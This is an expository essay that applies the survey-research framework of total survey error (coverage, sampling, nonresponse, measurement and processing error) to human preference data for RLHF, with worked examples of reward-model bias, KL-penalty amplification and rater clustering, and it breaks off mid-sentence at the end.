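# Sources of error in human preference data, judged by the standards of survey research

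## Preference data and the survey account of error

Preference data are records of people's judgments of a language model's responses, either a choice between two responses or a score for one. Developers use these records to train and test models. A rater (also called an annotator, labeler or crowdworker) is a person who makes these judgments.

Survey researchers study how to learn about a large group by questioning some of its members. Over several decades, they have described in detail how the answers can mislead. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argued that much of this work also applies to the labels people make for AI systems, including preference data. How much of it applies depends on how developers collect and use the data.

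### From a rater's choice to a tuned model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then train it further on example answers written by people. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), good example answers are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have one correct form to write down. Comparing two answers takes much less effort than writing an ideal one, so developers add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses such comparisons.

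A rater usually sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to many different models. The prompt was a request for the name of the South African president. One model's response was "Jacob Zuma". Another model's response named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The rater preferred the second response. Training then uses the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, which don't show whether the rater preferred the second for the right name, the fuller sentence or the advice to check.

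In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert explains that raters most often place their answer on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties, and then reduced the answers to A or B before training. The responses usually come from the model in training or a close relative of it, because models differ in how they write and comparisons between other models' outputs are less useful for training. Raters only judge whether one response is better than the other, so the preferred response can still be wrong, as can both.

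Most of this work goes through outside vendors. The developer and the vendor agree on long written instructions, and the data then arrive in weekly batches. Lambert outlines a smaller contract of about $500,000 over six weeks, in which the developer expects to discard much of the early batches.

When several raters judge the same pair, researchers have to combine their answers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used a majority vote. Its 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, compared long research reports, and at least three of them judged each pair.

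The comparisons then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict which response people would prefer. The standard link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. The function σ turns any difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the average loss over all n comparisons as small as possible:

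Loss = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater chooses B, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores closer together. Adding 10 to both scores would change neither the prediction nor the loss, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores.

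The same formula also converts a split among raters into a gap between scores. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the loss is smallest when the gap is log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. In general, if a share p of raters chooses A, the best-fitting gap is log(p / (1 − p)). Real datasets seldom have a hundred judgments of one pair, so the reward model has to pool information across similar prompts and responses, but its scores are still estimates of how raters divide.

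In the last step, the language model generates responses, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. Because the reward model is imperfect, developers add a penalty for moving away from the earlier version of the language model. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. A small τ gives the penalty little weight. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) treats both approaches together because both learn from the same human choices.

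### Human preferences among other training signals

As of 2026, developers supplement human comparisons with cheaper training signals. In mathematics and coding, a program can check an answer against a known solution or a set of tests. For open-ended tasks, many developers now write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model checks one at a time before a formula combines the results into a reward, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. AI systems also produce preference labels.

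NVIDIA's Nemotron models, whose training the company documents at length, give some idea of the balance between verifiable rewards and preference data. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the main reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards across tasks from software engineering to chat. Earlier, a reward model chose the best of several candidate responses for the chat examples. For the successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a "teacher" model for chat, trained mainly by RLHF on a blend that included newly collected preference data.

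A reward model can also carry old judgments into later projects. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trained its reward model on two sets of human comparisons and a synthetic safety set. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected no new human labels and used a reward model that others had already released for its RLHF stage. Teams that reuse a reward model this way inherit any errors in the original data and are poorly placed to find them.

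The leading closed developers reveal less. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not describe human preference data. Lambert concludes that nobody outside the labs knows how much of the newest models' preference data comes from humans and how much from AI. In public training recipes, human choices no longer drive most of the training. They still affect how an assistant talks to people, where no program can check the answer, and they can also shape the newer training signals. For example, the expert comparisons of research reports were used to train a model that writes rubrics.

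### Total survey error

Total survey error is the framework survey researchers use to attribute the error in an estimate to the steps that produced it. Researchers began developing it in the 1940s. *The total survey error framework* in Bit by Bit, a textbook on social research, divides the sources of error into representation, which concerns who answers, and measurement, which concerns what can be learned from their answers. A good estimate needs both, since even a perfect sample yields a bad estimate if the question is bad.

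Errors also differ in how they behave under repetition. Imagine running the same survey a thousand times. Bias is the distance between the average of the thousand estimates and the truth, and variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. The usual summary is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth:

Mean squared error = bias² + variance

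Ripberger's *Total Survey Error (TSE) and Total Survey Quality (TSQ)* illustrates variance with the 2024 presidential vote in Cleveland County, Oklahoma, where Donald Trump won 56.35%. Three random samples of 500 ballots gave 58.0%, 54.8% and 55.8%. A researcher with only one of those samples could still estimate the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 2.2 percentage points, but could not calculate bias from the sample. If the sample had left out part of the county, the researcher could have detected the bias only by checking against the true result, and preference data nearly always lack such an outside check.

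The framework divides each of the two sides into kinds of error, based on the step where the error enters. Most of the survey examples below come from Ripberger.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | In a survey | In preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The frame, meaning the list or platform that supplies respondents, leaves out part of the target population or includes outsiders | A telephone survey misses households that have only cell phones | Some groups of users have no members on the crowdwork platform |
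| Sampling | Researchers select only some members of the frame | Two random samples give different unemployment rates | A different set of raters from the same platform would have split differently |
| Nonresponse | People who take part, or who answer a given question, differ from those who do not | People on very low incomes answer less often | Raters who accept the task differ from those who decline it, or raters skip the hard pairs |
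| Measurement | The recorded answer departs from the judgment the researcher wanted | People overreport voting | A rater takes "better" to mean "longer", or picks the first acceptable response |
| Processing | Cleaning, filtering, converting or combining the answers alters them | A clerk enters 5 instead of 50 | Software reduces an eight-point scale to a binary choice |

Ripberger lists two more kinds of error. Adjustment error comes from faulty weights and fits under processing. Specification error occurs when a question measures a different concept from the one intended, and it fits under measurement. This error is easy to make in preference work, where a developer may want to know which answer serves users best but ask raters which one they like.

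The table covers the raters, but a developer also selects the items they label. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a set of slides for a course at a survey research conference, adds a separate column to the framework for these items. Preference data need two such columns, one for the choice of prompts and one for the pair of responses that a person or model supplies to each prompt. The *Rufus-Air* team, for instance, found instruction-following prompts unsuitable for its RLHF stage because the reward model could not judge them reliably. Even a perfectly representative group of raters would not fill a gap like that in the prompts, and they could not express a preference for a short, plain answer if both responses were long.

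*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) extends the framework to AI evaluation as "total evaluation error" and applies it to 141 safety test items. The choice of judge, from a panel of three, accounted for 43.8% of the variance in scores, and interactions between judge and item accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%, so adding judges would stabilize the scores more than rewording prompts would. The method measures only reliability, so three judges with the same bias would still be rated highly reliable.

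### Whether labeling is a kind of survey

Eckman and colleagues (2024) begin their argument by noting that a labeling task looks like a web survey. Both show people a question, some material to read and a closed set of answers, and in both the question may be about a fact (does this photo contain a bicycle?) or an opinion (which response is more helpful?).

A survey respondent has to understand the question, recall what is relevant, form a judgment and fit it to one of the available answers. Respondents can fail at any of these steps, and many save effort by settling for an acceptable answer, which survey researchers call satisficing. Raters go through the same steps, so the same failures should appear in their labels. There is some experimental support for this. In one trial, raters who judged hate speech and offensive language on two separate screens flagged more of each than raters who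 judged both on one screen.

The next premise is that people's characteristics affect whether they take up labeling and how they label. When the same characteristics affect both, the labels lean toward the views of those who take part. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a keen cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes, who is more likely to accept a job labeling photos of possible violations and more likely to see violations in them. They expect this bias to be common, and preference data to be especially prone to it because the questions ask for opinions. Researchers cannot test this hypothesis on many datasets because nobody recorded who the raters were.

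Finally, a model learns the bias in the labels it is trained on. The paper cites two studies in which models trained on labels from different groups, such as women and men, made different predictions. If all this holds, labels, like survey answers, should be accurate and come from people who represent the relevant population. The evidence is indirect for preference data, since the experiments mostly concern offensive language and similar labels. But the reasoning does not depend on that subject, and choosing between two chatbot replies is more like answering an opinion poll than flagging a tweet is.

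Eckman and colleagues concede three differences between rating and answering a survey. Raters do one task, repeat it many times, and often decide when to stop, whereas a survey asks many different questions and then ends. These differences hardly weaken the comparison, because repetition makes boredom and fatigue more likely, and survey researchers know those problems well.

The second concession is that surveys usually ask people about themselves and labeling tasks usually ask about an outside object. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the difference into symbols. In a survey, the answer of person i on occasion t is

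Y_it = μ_i + ε_it

where μ_i is the truth about that person and ε_it is error. Somebody who watches three hours of television a day might report two hours on one occasion and four on another. In labeling, the conventional model is

Y_ijt = μ_j + ε_ijt

and the truth μ_j now belongs to item j, whoever the rater is. Two raters who disagree about whether a photo shows a bicycle cannot both be right. Two raters who prefer different replies can. Chew and colleagues therefore extend the model to let the true label vary from rater to rater, and they offer a test of which version better fits a given dataset. The choice has practical consequences. A majority vote removes mistakes if the truth belongs to the item, and removes real opinions if it belongs to the people. Either version also takes for granted that there is a true value to find, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls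 into question for raters who hold no view.

Coyne raises a more basic objection, though the paper addresses RLHF in general and not the survey comparison. Raters can play three roles. They can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide how a system should behave because they represent the wider population. A rater who applies company policy to a new case is not a survey respondent, and the developer may freely overrule that rater. A doctor who checks medical answers is chosen for expertise, and a random sample of adults would do the job worse. The survey comparison fits when raters provide evidence about what a community thinks or act as its representatives. Many projects ask raters to fill several of these roles at once with a single question about which response is better. Even if a developer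 uses raters only to extend its own judgment, the measurement side of the framework still applies, though the representation side is much less relevant.

Machine learning researchers are most likely to press the last concession. A survey estimates a quantity, such as the share of adults without health insurance, whereas a labeling project collects data to learn a function that predicts labels for unlabeled cases. According to the course slides by Eckman and colleagues, survey researchers therefore want rare groups in proportion to their numbers, while machine learning teams often oversample them so that the model has enough examples to learn from. Labeling projects also tend to collect around three judgments on each of thousands of items, and three people cannot represent a population. The slides report that machine learning teams typically make no correction for unrepresentative raters,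 which PAIR, a method for weighting raters, is meant to provide.

Eckman and colleagues reply that the labels for any one item need not mirror the population as long as the whole collection does. That seems right, because a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula learns to predict the share of raters who prefer one response to another. If the raters lean one way on a whole class of prompts, the model learns that lean, and more comparisons of the same kind only make its estimate of the lean more precise.

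### An invented example: cautious or blunt

Suppose a developer runs an assistant for adults, and many of them describe a minor symptom and ask whether it is serious. The assistant can give a cautious reply, which goes through what might be wrong and recommends a doctor, or a blunt reply, which names the most likely cause and tells the user to wait a few days. The developer wants to know what share of adult users prefers the cautious reply to such prompts. The target population is all adult users of the assistant, and the true share is 50%, meaning that half would choose the cautious reply if they all read both replies with care and answered sincerely.

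Under ideal conditions, the developer draws 1,000 of these users at random, all of them take part, each judges one pair, and nobody mishandles the answers. Only sampling error is left. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 47% and 53%.

If a flaw in the process makes the estimate average 60%, the bias is 10 points. In proportions, bias² is 0.01 and the variance is 0.00024, which gives a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 10.1 points. Hiring 10,000 raters instead of 1,000 reduces the typical error to 10.0 points.

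In a survey report this would be an embarrassing error of ten points, but training can make it larger. A share of 50% corresponds to a reward gap of 0 between the two replies, and a share of 60% to a gap of log(60/40), about 0.41. The optimal solution to the objective with the drift penalty multiplies the odds of one reply over the other by e^(gap/τ). If the assistant gave the two replies equally often before training and τ is 1, it will now be cautious 60% of the time. If τ is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the assistant will be cautious 98% of the time, even though the population is evenly divided.

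Some of that comes from the method itself. If 60% really had preferred caution, the other 40% would have fared just as badly. The method also amplifies chance errors. At the same τ, an unbiased sample that came out at 51.6% by chance would make the assistant cautious about 65% of the time. But chance errors favour caution on some classes of prompts and bluntness on others, while a flaw in who answers or how the question is worded can push the same way on every class it affects.

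The size of the bias is also a poor guide to the harm it does. If 80% of users preferred caution and the data showed 90%, the error would again be ten points, but at a τ of 0.1 the assistant would be cautious almost every time with either figure. Bias does the most harm on the questions that divide users most evenly.

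## Coverage error and the question of whose preferences count

Coverage error comes in two forms. Undercoverage occurs when the frame (here, the platform that supplies the raters) leaves out some members of the target population. Overcoverage occurs when the frame includes people outside that population, such as raters who never use the assistant they help to train.

A 70-year-old user of the developer's assistant who has no account on any crowdwork platform cannot be selected in a sample drawn from one, so her absence contributes to coverage error. If she had an account but the vendor happened to give the task to other members, her absence would contribute to sampling error. If she received an invitation and ignored it, her absence would contribute to nonresponse error. Coverage and nonresponse error are harder to separate here than in a telephone survey, because joining a platform is itself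 a decision to take part, but the remedies differ. Hiring more raters from the same platform reduces sampling error, and better pay may persuade people who would otherwise decline, but neither reaches someone without an account.

### The size of the bias

Let c be the share of the target population that the frame covers. Let Y_c be the share of covered people who prefer the cautious reply, and Y_n the share among the people whom the frame leaves out. The true share is

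Y = c × Y_c + (1 − c) × Y_n

A developer who asked everyone on the platform would get Y_c. The difference between that estimate and the truth is

Coverage bias = Y_c − Y = (1 − c) × (Y_c − Y_n)

Coverage bias is the share of people not covered times the difference in average preferences between covered and uncovered people. It disappears if nobody is missing, or if the missing people have the same preferences on average as everyone else. People in the frame who don't belong to the target population add a similar error, equal to their share of the frame times the difference between their average preferences and those of the people in the frame who do belong.

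In the running example, suppose the platform covers 40% of the assistant's adult users. Of these, 45% prefer the cautious reply, perhaps because people who do paid tasks online are younger and more used to chatbots. Of the other 60% of users, 53.3% prefer it. The true share is still 50%, but the developer's estimate falls to 45%, a coverage error of 0.6 × (45 − 53.3) = −5 points. With 1,000 raters, the usual 95% interval would run from about 42% to 48% and exclude the true share. After training with the earlier settings and a τ of 0.1, the assistant would give the cautious reply about 12% of the time.

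The data are consistent with a wide range of true shares because nobody asked the missing 60% of users. The true share preferring caution would be 18% if all of them preferred bluntness and 78% if all of them preferred caution. Only outside information or an assumption about the missing users can narrow that range. A real crowdwork platform probably covers far less than 40%, reaching at most a few percent of a large assistant's users. At that level of coverage, the bias nearly equals the full difference in preferences between the platform's members and everyone else.

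The error also depends on whom the developer wants to represent. Suppose half of a country's adults use the assistant, including all of the platform's members, and 60% of the non-users would prefer caution. If the target population is all adults, the true share is 55%, and the same 45% estimate is wrong by ten points.

### Choosing a target population

Developers seldom say which population they have in mind. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) and checked whether developers intended to match particular demographics. The closest statement was in Google's first Gemini report, which said that "certain" data projects considered diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity. Google did not say whether these projects included preference data. Survey researchers have not settled the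 matter either. Eckman and colleagues note in a footnote that they leave "population" undefined, and ask whether it should mean the people who use a model or the people it affects.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, has an unusually frank section on whose preferences the model was aligned to. These were a mixture of the preferences of the raters, the researchers who wrote their instructions, and the customers whose prompts the raters judged. The team did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and named the wider public and the end users of customers' products as others with a stake.

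Current users are the easiest population to reach, because the developer already has a list of accounts and could draw a random sample from it. But the list omits people who tried the assistant and left because it served them badly, so a developer who consults only current users may go on serving the same people. The developer also has to decide whether to count users or uses, since counting uses gives far more weight to someone who sends a hundred messages a day. Business customers and end users are also different populations. The InstructGPT team gave the example of a customer who wants people to spend as long as possible on a platform, which may not be what those people want.

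In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) start instead from everyone a system will affect, which would include a job applicant whose CV an employer feeds to a model. This is the most morally defensible choice and the hardest to turn into a sampling frame, because no list of such people exists and some of them, such as small children, can't fill in a questionnaire. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or letting stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their say to others. All of these methods still require someone to decide who counts as affected.

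Pollsters know a country's adult public better than any other population, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) sampled it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The researchers, most of them at Meta, had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. The team also released 233,319 comparisons from raters in the same countries, balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. YouGov's panels are online, so they probably miss adults without internet access, but a reader can at least identify who is missing. A public sample also includes people who will never use the assistant, and a developer who pools several countries must decide whether to weight them equally or by population.

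The last candidate population is domain experts. Coverage error here means leaving out specialties or schools of thought, and it hardly matters whether the experts resemble the public in age or income.

### Expertise against representativeness

Many machine learning researchers would say that developers need better raters far more than representative ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make a strong case for this in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Their dataset, which NVIDIA released, contains about 40,000 comparisons on general questions, science, code and tasks in languages other than English. The raters for science needed a relevant degree, those for code had worked as software engineers, and those for other languages had to be fluent. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists even though they have the strongest models, which suggests that specialists'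 judgments are still worth paying for.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on the prompt. It succeeds when raters provide evidence about a fact, as in Coyne's example of medication dosage. Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, and the two replies give different figures. Raters drawn from a frame of only pharmacists will give the right answer, even though the frame covers almost none of the public. A flawless random sample of adults would measure how many adults know the dose, and if most of them were wrong, the reward model would learn the wrong dose.

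At the other extreme, suppose a user asks for the lyrics of a popular song that contains offensive words. Whether it is offensive to reproduce them depends on what a community finds offensive, and a rater with a degree is not thereby qualified to decide that for everyone. Coyne would accept either a representative pool of raters or raters who are good at detecting what others think. Coyne also thinks the public's views should count in the harder case of whether an assistant should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The result is a fact, but Coyne argues that the decision to refuse raises a question of democratic legitimacy. This is debatable, since people who are wrong about the result may be the most in favor of refusing.

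The running example falls in between. Doctors know how often a given symptom turns out to be serious and how much harm a delay of a few days would do. They have no special knowledge of how much worry, time and expense a user would accept to rule out a small risk. A panel of doctors might also lean toward caution because doctors get blamed for missed diagnoses. It would be sensible to have doctors reject the medically unsafe replies and users choose among the rest. Coyne makes a similar recommendation more generally: developers should collect data separately for each quality they want to instil, with raters chosen to suit that quality. Coyne leaves open how to weigh the separate judgments against each other when they conflict.

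Most real prompts probably involve both fact and taste. Even for code, Wang and colleagues asked raters to judge whether a program had enough comments and followed established style, which are matters of convention among programmers. When one question covers both, experts recruited for their knowledge of the facts also decide the matters of taste.

Members of a small minority may be better placed than experts in the usual sense to see whether a reply would harm their group, but a sample that mirrors the population will contain very few of them. Coyne therefore distinguishes a representative pool, which matches the make-up of the population, from a diverse pool, which includes a wide range of people regardless of each group's share of the population.

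### Who the raters have been

Early projects used small pools of raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper, argues that a model's raters should include members of the groups it will affect. In an optional survey, 21 raters reported a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports the results of a voluntary survey of these contractors, which 19 people answered. Of the respondents, 22% (about four people) were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nearly three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and about nine in ten had a degree. Later writers, including Eckman and colleagues, quote the nationality figures as the make-up of the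 whole workforce.

OpenAI also screened candidates for agreement with its own researchers. Both groups flagged sensitive content in a set of texts and ranked several model outputs, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. This screening is reasonable if raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, but it makes the pool a poor guide to what other people think. In the running example, suppose the researchers favour caution, and their screening test admits 80% of the platform members who prefer the cautious reply but only half of those who prefer the blunt one. The share that prefers caution then rises from 45% on the platform to 57% among the raters, so a five-point underestimate becomes a seven-point overestimate.

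Chalkidis reports that in 2022 Anthropic mainly recruited experienced American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, favoured the most prolific, and did not filter them by agreement. About 68% were White and more than 70% had a degree. Chalkidis found no rater demographics for the recent models in the six model families, although journalists have reported since 2023 that companies outsource much of this work to poorer countries.

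Public information about the workforces of 2025 and 2026 therefore comes mostly from separate datasets and benchmarks. The 6,400 raters of Wang and colleagues came from 77 countries and regions. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer, recruited 56% of its raters in India, 24% in Nigeria, 8% each in Brazil and Pakistan, and 4% in Ethiopia, to capture a range of computer habits. Its vendor generally looked for a bachelor's degree or higher even in the "non-technical" pool, where 40% were engineering graduates. *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, drew 89% of its raters from people aged 18 to 40. It presents this as an advantage, on the grounds that such raters know current trends and can speak for "fashion-conscious consumers". The target population seems to have been chosen after the fact to fit the raters.

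Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, checked 2,667 rating and labeling tasks in language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported the recruitment method for 90% of the tasks, but the annotators' language proficiency for only 24%.

### Do platform members think differently?

A skewed pool produces no bias if its members prefer the same things as everyone else. The best available comparison concerns attitudes to AI. In November and December 2024, researchers who regularly survey Americans about AI asked two groups of adults the same questions. One group was 1,510 members of Prolific, a platform that supplies participants for academic studies and raters for AI projects. The researchers used its "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The other group was 1,099 people from Ipsos and other commercial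 panels, recruited to match the census on education and income as well.

| | Prolific | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Has at least a bachelor's degree | 51% | 39% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
| Works with AI | 31% | 19% |
| Supports a ban on developing sentient AI | 57% | 66% |

After weighting to the census, the two groups still differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Prolific members saw less risk in AI and had less moral concern for it. The nine-point gap on the ban is nearly twice the error in the running example. The researchers could not explain the gaps by differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI, which together accounted for only about 4% of the difference in moral concern. On four of the six scales they examined, these characteristics predicted a gap in the opposite direction, so adjusting for them would have moved the groups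 further apart. Post-stratification, which weights groups of raters to match the population, may therefore fail to close such gaps and could widen them.

The Ipsos group is an imperfect benchmark because people volunteer for commercial panels too, and the gaps between the two groups reflect both coverage error and nonresponse. AI is also the subject on which regular users of an online platform are most likely to differ from other people. The two groups might well agree about which of two recipes is clearer. But assistants often get questions about AI itself, and a developer who uses Prolific to collect preferences about those answers should expect them to be skewed.

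### Prompts as a second population

Prompts also have a target population, usually the requests that users will send once the model is in service. The same formula applies. Suppose 30% of users' questions about minor symptoms are in languages missing from the prompt set, and 57% of users prefer caution on those questions, compared with 47% on the rest. The true share preferring caution is 50%, but the estimate is 47%, even if the raters are representative.

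InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers of OpenAI's API. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that this biased the group toward the company's own networks. A language classifier labeled 96% of the data as English, and the team thought the real figure might be 99% or more. Only 3.9% of the test prompts asked for advice, as the cautious-or-blunt question does. The team also removed prompts that contained identifying personal details, which probably excluded some requests in which people described their own lives.

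Newer datasets have broader coverage but similar gaps. Wang and colleagues compare their dataset with eight earlier general preference datasets, only one of which was multilingual. The multilingual portion of their own dataset covers 13 languages, but 30% of it is Chinese, and it includes no Hindi, Arabic or Bengali. The language proportions follow those in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023, so the sampling frame is limited to early users who chose to share their chats. In other projects, including Anthropic's in 2022 and Meta's Llama 2, the raters wrote the prompts themselves, so any group missing from the raters was also missing from the prompt writers. Chalkidis found the selection of prompts poorly documented across all six model families.

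A survey produces no answer for a person it has missed, but a reward model trained on no Hindi comparisons will still score a reply to a Hindi prompt, by extrapolating from other languages. This sometimes works. InstructGPT could follow instructions in French despite having very little French data, although it often replied in English, and the team did not measure how well it did. The skill of following instructions can plausibly carry over between languages, but English comparisons offer little evidence of how blunt Hindi speakers want medical advice to be.

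The candidate responses can have gaps too. Zhang and colleagues showed their 15,000 participants everyday prompts with four responses, three of them written to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones, or an emphasis on security or self-expression. Participants' choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers clustered on the secular and self-expressive side, and only 41% of participants' scores fell in the range the models covered. On average, sets of four responses sampled from a model in the ordinary way included a traditional one 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

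## Sampling error when a few raters supply most of the labels

Sampling error arises because a developer collects labels from only some members of the frame. In the ideal version of the running example, the developer drew 1,000 users at random and each judged one pair, which gave a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. In real preference data, the raters usually volunteer, and a few dozen of them may each supply thousands of labels. Both facts change what a margin of error means, and the second can make a margin calculated in the usual way more than ten times too small.

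### Probability samples and opt-in pools

In a probability sample, every member of the frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Because the researcher controls the selection, probability theory describes how much estimates would vary across repeated samples. For a simple random sample of n people, the standard error of a proportion p is √(p(1 − p)/n), and this formula requires no assumption about how people's opinions relate to their age, income or spare time.

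Crowdwork platforms supply opt-in samples. A vendor posts a task, and members who notice it in time and like the pay accept it. Nobody knows how likely any particular member was to become a rater, so a margin of error for such a pool requires a model of how members became raters, and the margin is wrong if the model is wrong. The simplest model treats the raters as a random sample. A more plausible one assumes this only within groups, such as women over 50 with a degree, and then weights the groups.

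Random selection doesn't guarantee a small total error either. The course slides by Eckman and colleagues reproduce a 2016 Pew Research Center comparison of online samples against 20 benchmarks. The opt-in samples on the slide had average errors of 5.8 to 8.1 points. Pew's own panel, recruited by random selection, had an average error of 7.8 points, probably in part because many of the people Pew selected never joined or later dropped out. The margin of error for a probability sample has a sound basis, but it covers only sampling error.

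### Clustering and the design effect

Suppose the developer hires 50 raters, and each judges 2,000 pairs of cautious and blunt replies, for a total of 100,000 labels. If the labels were independent, the standard error would be √(0.25/100,000), or 0.16 percentage points.

A rater who dislikes fuss will choose the blunt reply again and again. Her first few labels show this preference, and the next thousand mostly confirm it. Survey researchers call this problem clustering, and it also arises when they save money by interviewing many people in the same school or on the same block. They measure it with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which here is the correlation between two labels from the same rater. It is 0 if a rater's labels resemble each other no more than they resemble another rater's, and 1 if each rater gives the same answer every time.

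With n labels in total and m from each rater, the variance of the estimated share is

Variance = (p(1 − p) / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The 1 in the brackets represents the variance of each label on its own, and (m − 1)ρ represents the label's correlation with the other m − 1 labels from the same person. The full expression in brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent labels that would give an equally precise estimate.

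If ρ is 0.1, the design effect for the 50 raters is 1 + 1,999 × 0.1, or 200.9. Their 100,000 labels are worth about 500 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.2 points instead of 0.16. The same number of labels would be far more informative if more people supplied them:

| Raters | Labels from each | Design effect | Effective sample | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,000 | 200.9 | 498 | 2.2 |
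| 500 | 200 | 20.9 | 4,785 | 0.7 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 2.9 | 34,483 | 0.27 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.16 |

As m grows, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling equal to the number of raters divided by ρ. For 50 raters and a ρ of 0.1, the ceiling is 500. The first 20 labels from each rater, 1,000 in all, are equivalent to 345 independent labels, and the other 99,000 add the equivalent of only 153 more.

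Uneven workloads increase the sampling error further. Suppose 10 of the 50 raters supply 8,000 labels each and the other 40 supply 500 each. The total is still 100,000, but the effective sample falls to about 150 and the standard error rises to 4 points. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a similarly uneven group at Anthropic, made up of about 30 "select" workers who were regularly sent high-priority tasks. Roughly half of them came from Mechanical Turk, and in a typical week that half supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons. OpenAI's pool for InstructGPT was only slightly larger, at about 40 contractors.

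In the running example, a standard error of 2.2 points means that the estimate will usually fall between about 45.6% and 54.4%. If an unlucky pool put the estimate at the upper end, training with a τ of 0.1 would make the assistant cautious about 85% of the time. Chance errors also may not cancel across classes of prompts. If the same 50 people also judge questions about money and home repairs, and those who prefer caution in medicine prefer it there too, then all three estimates err in the same direction, and the chance error acts like a bias within that dataset.

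Raters can also resemble each other. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same formula to raters who share a vendor, a region and working conditions. In its example, 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, each rater gives one label, and ρ within a cluster is 0.1, so the effective sample is about 48. The value of ρ is illustrative, and nobody has shown that raters at the same vendor agree to that extent. If they do, a developer gains little by hiring more people from that vendor.

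### Measured differences between raters

Everything above depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which has rarely been measured. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has measured it directly among RLHF raters. Many public datasets can't be used to measure it because they don't record which labels came from the same person.

The closest evidence comes from a small study of fiction. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates each read 60 pairs of short stories and chose the better story in each pair, overall and on five separate qualities. The researchers fitted models with separate terms for raters and for pairs. On the log-odds scale, the median variance was 0.38 between raters and 0.28 between pairs. The usual conversion assigns a further π²/3, or 3.29, to the remaining randomness in each choice, so

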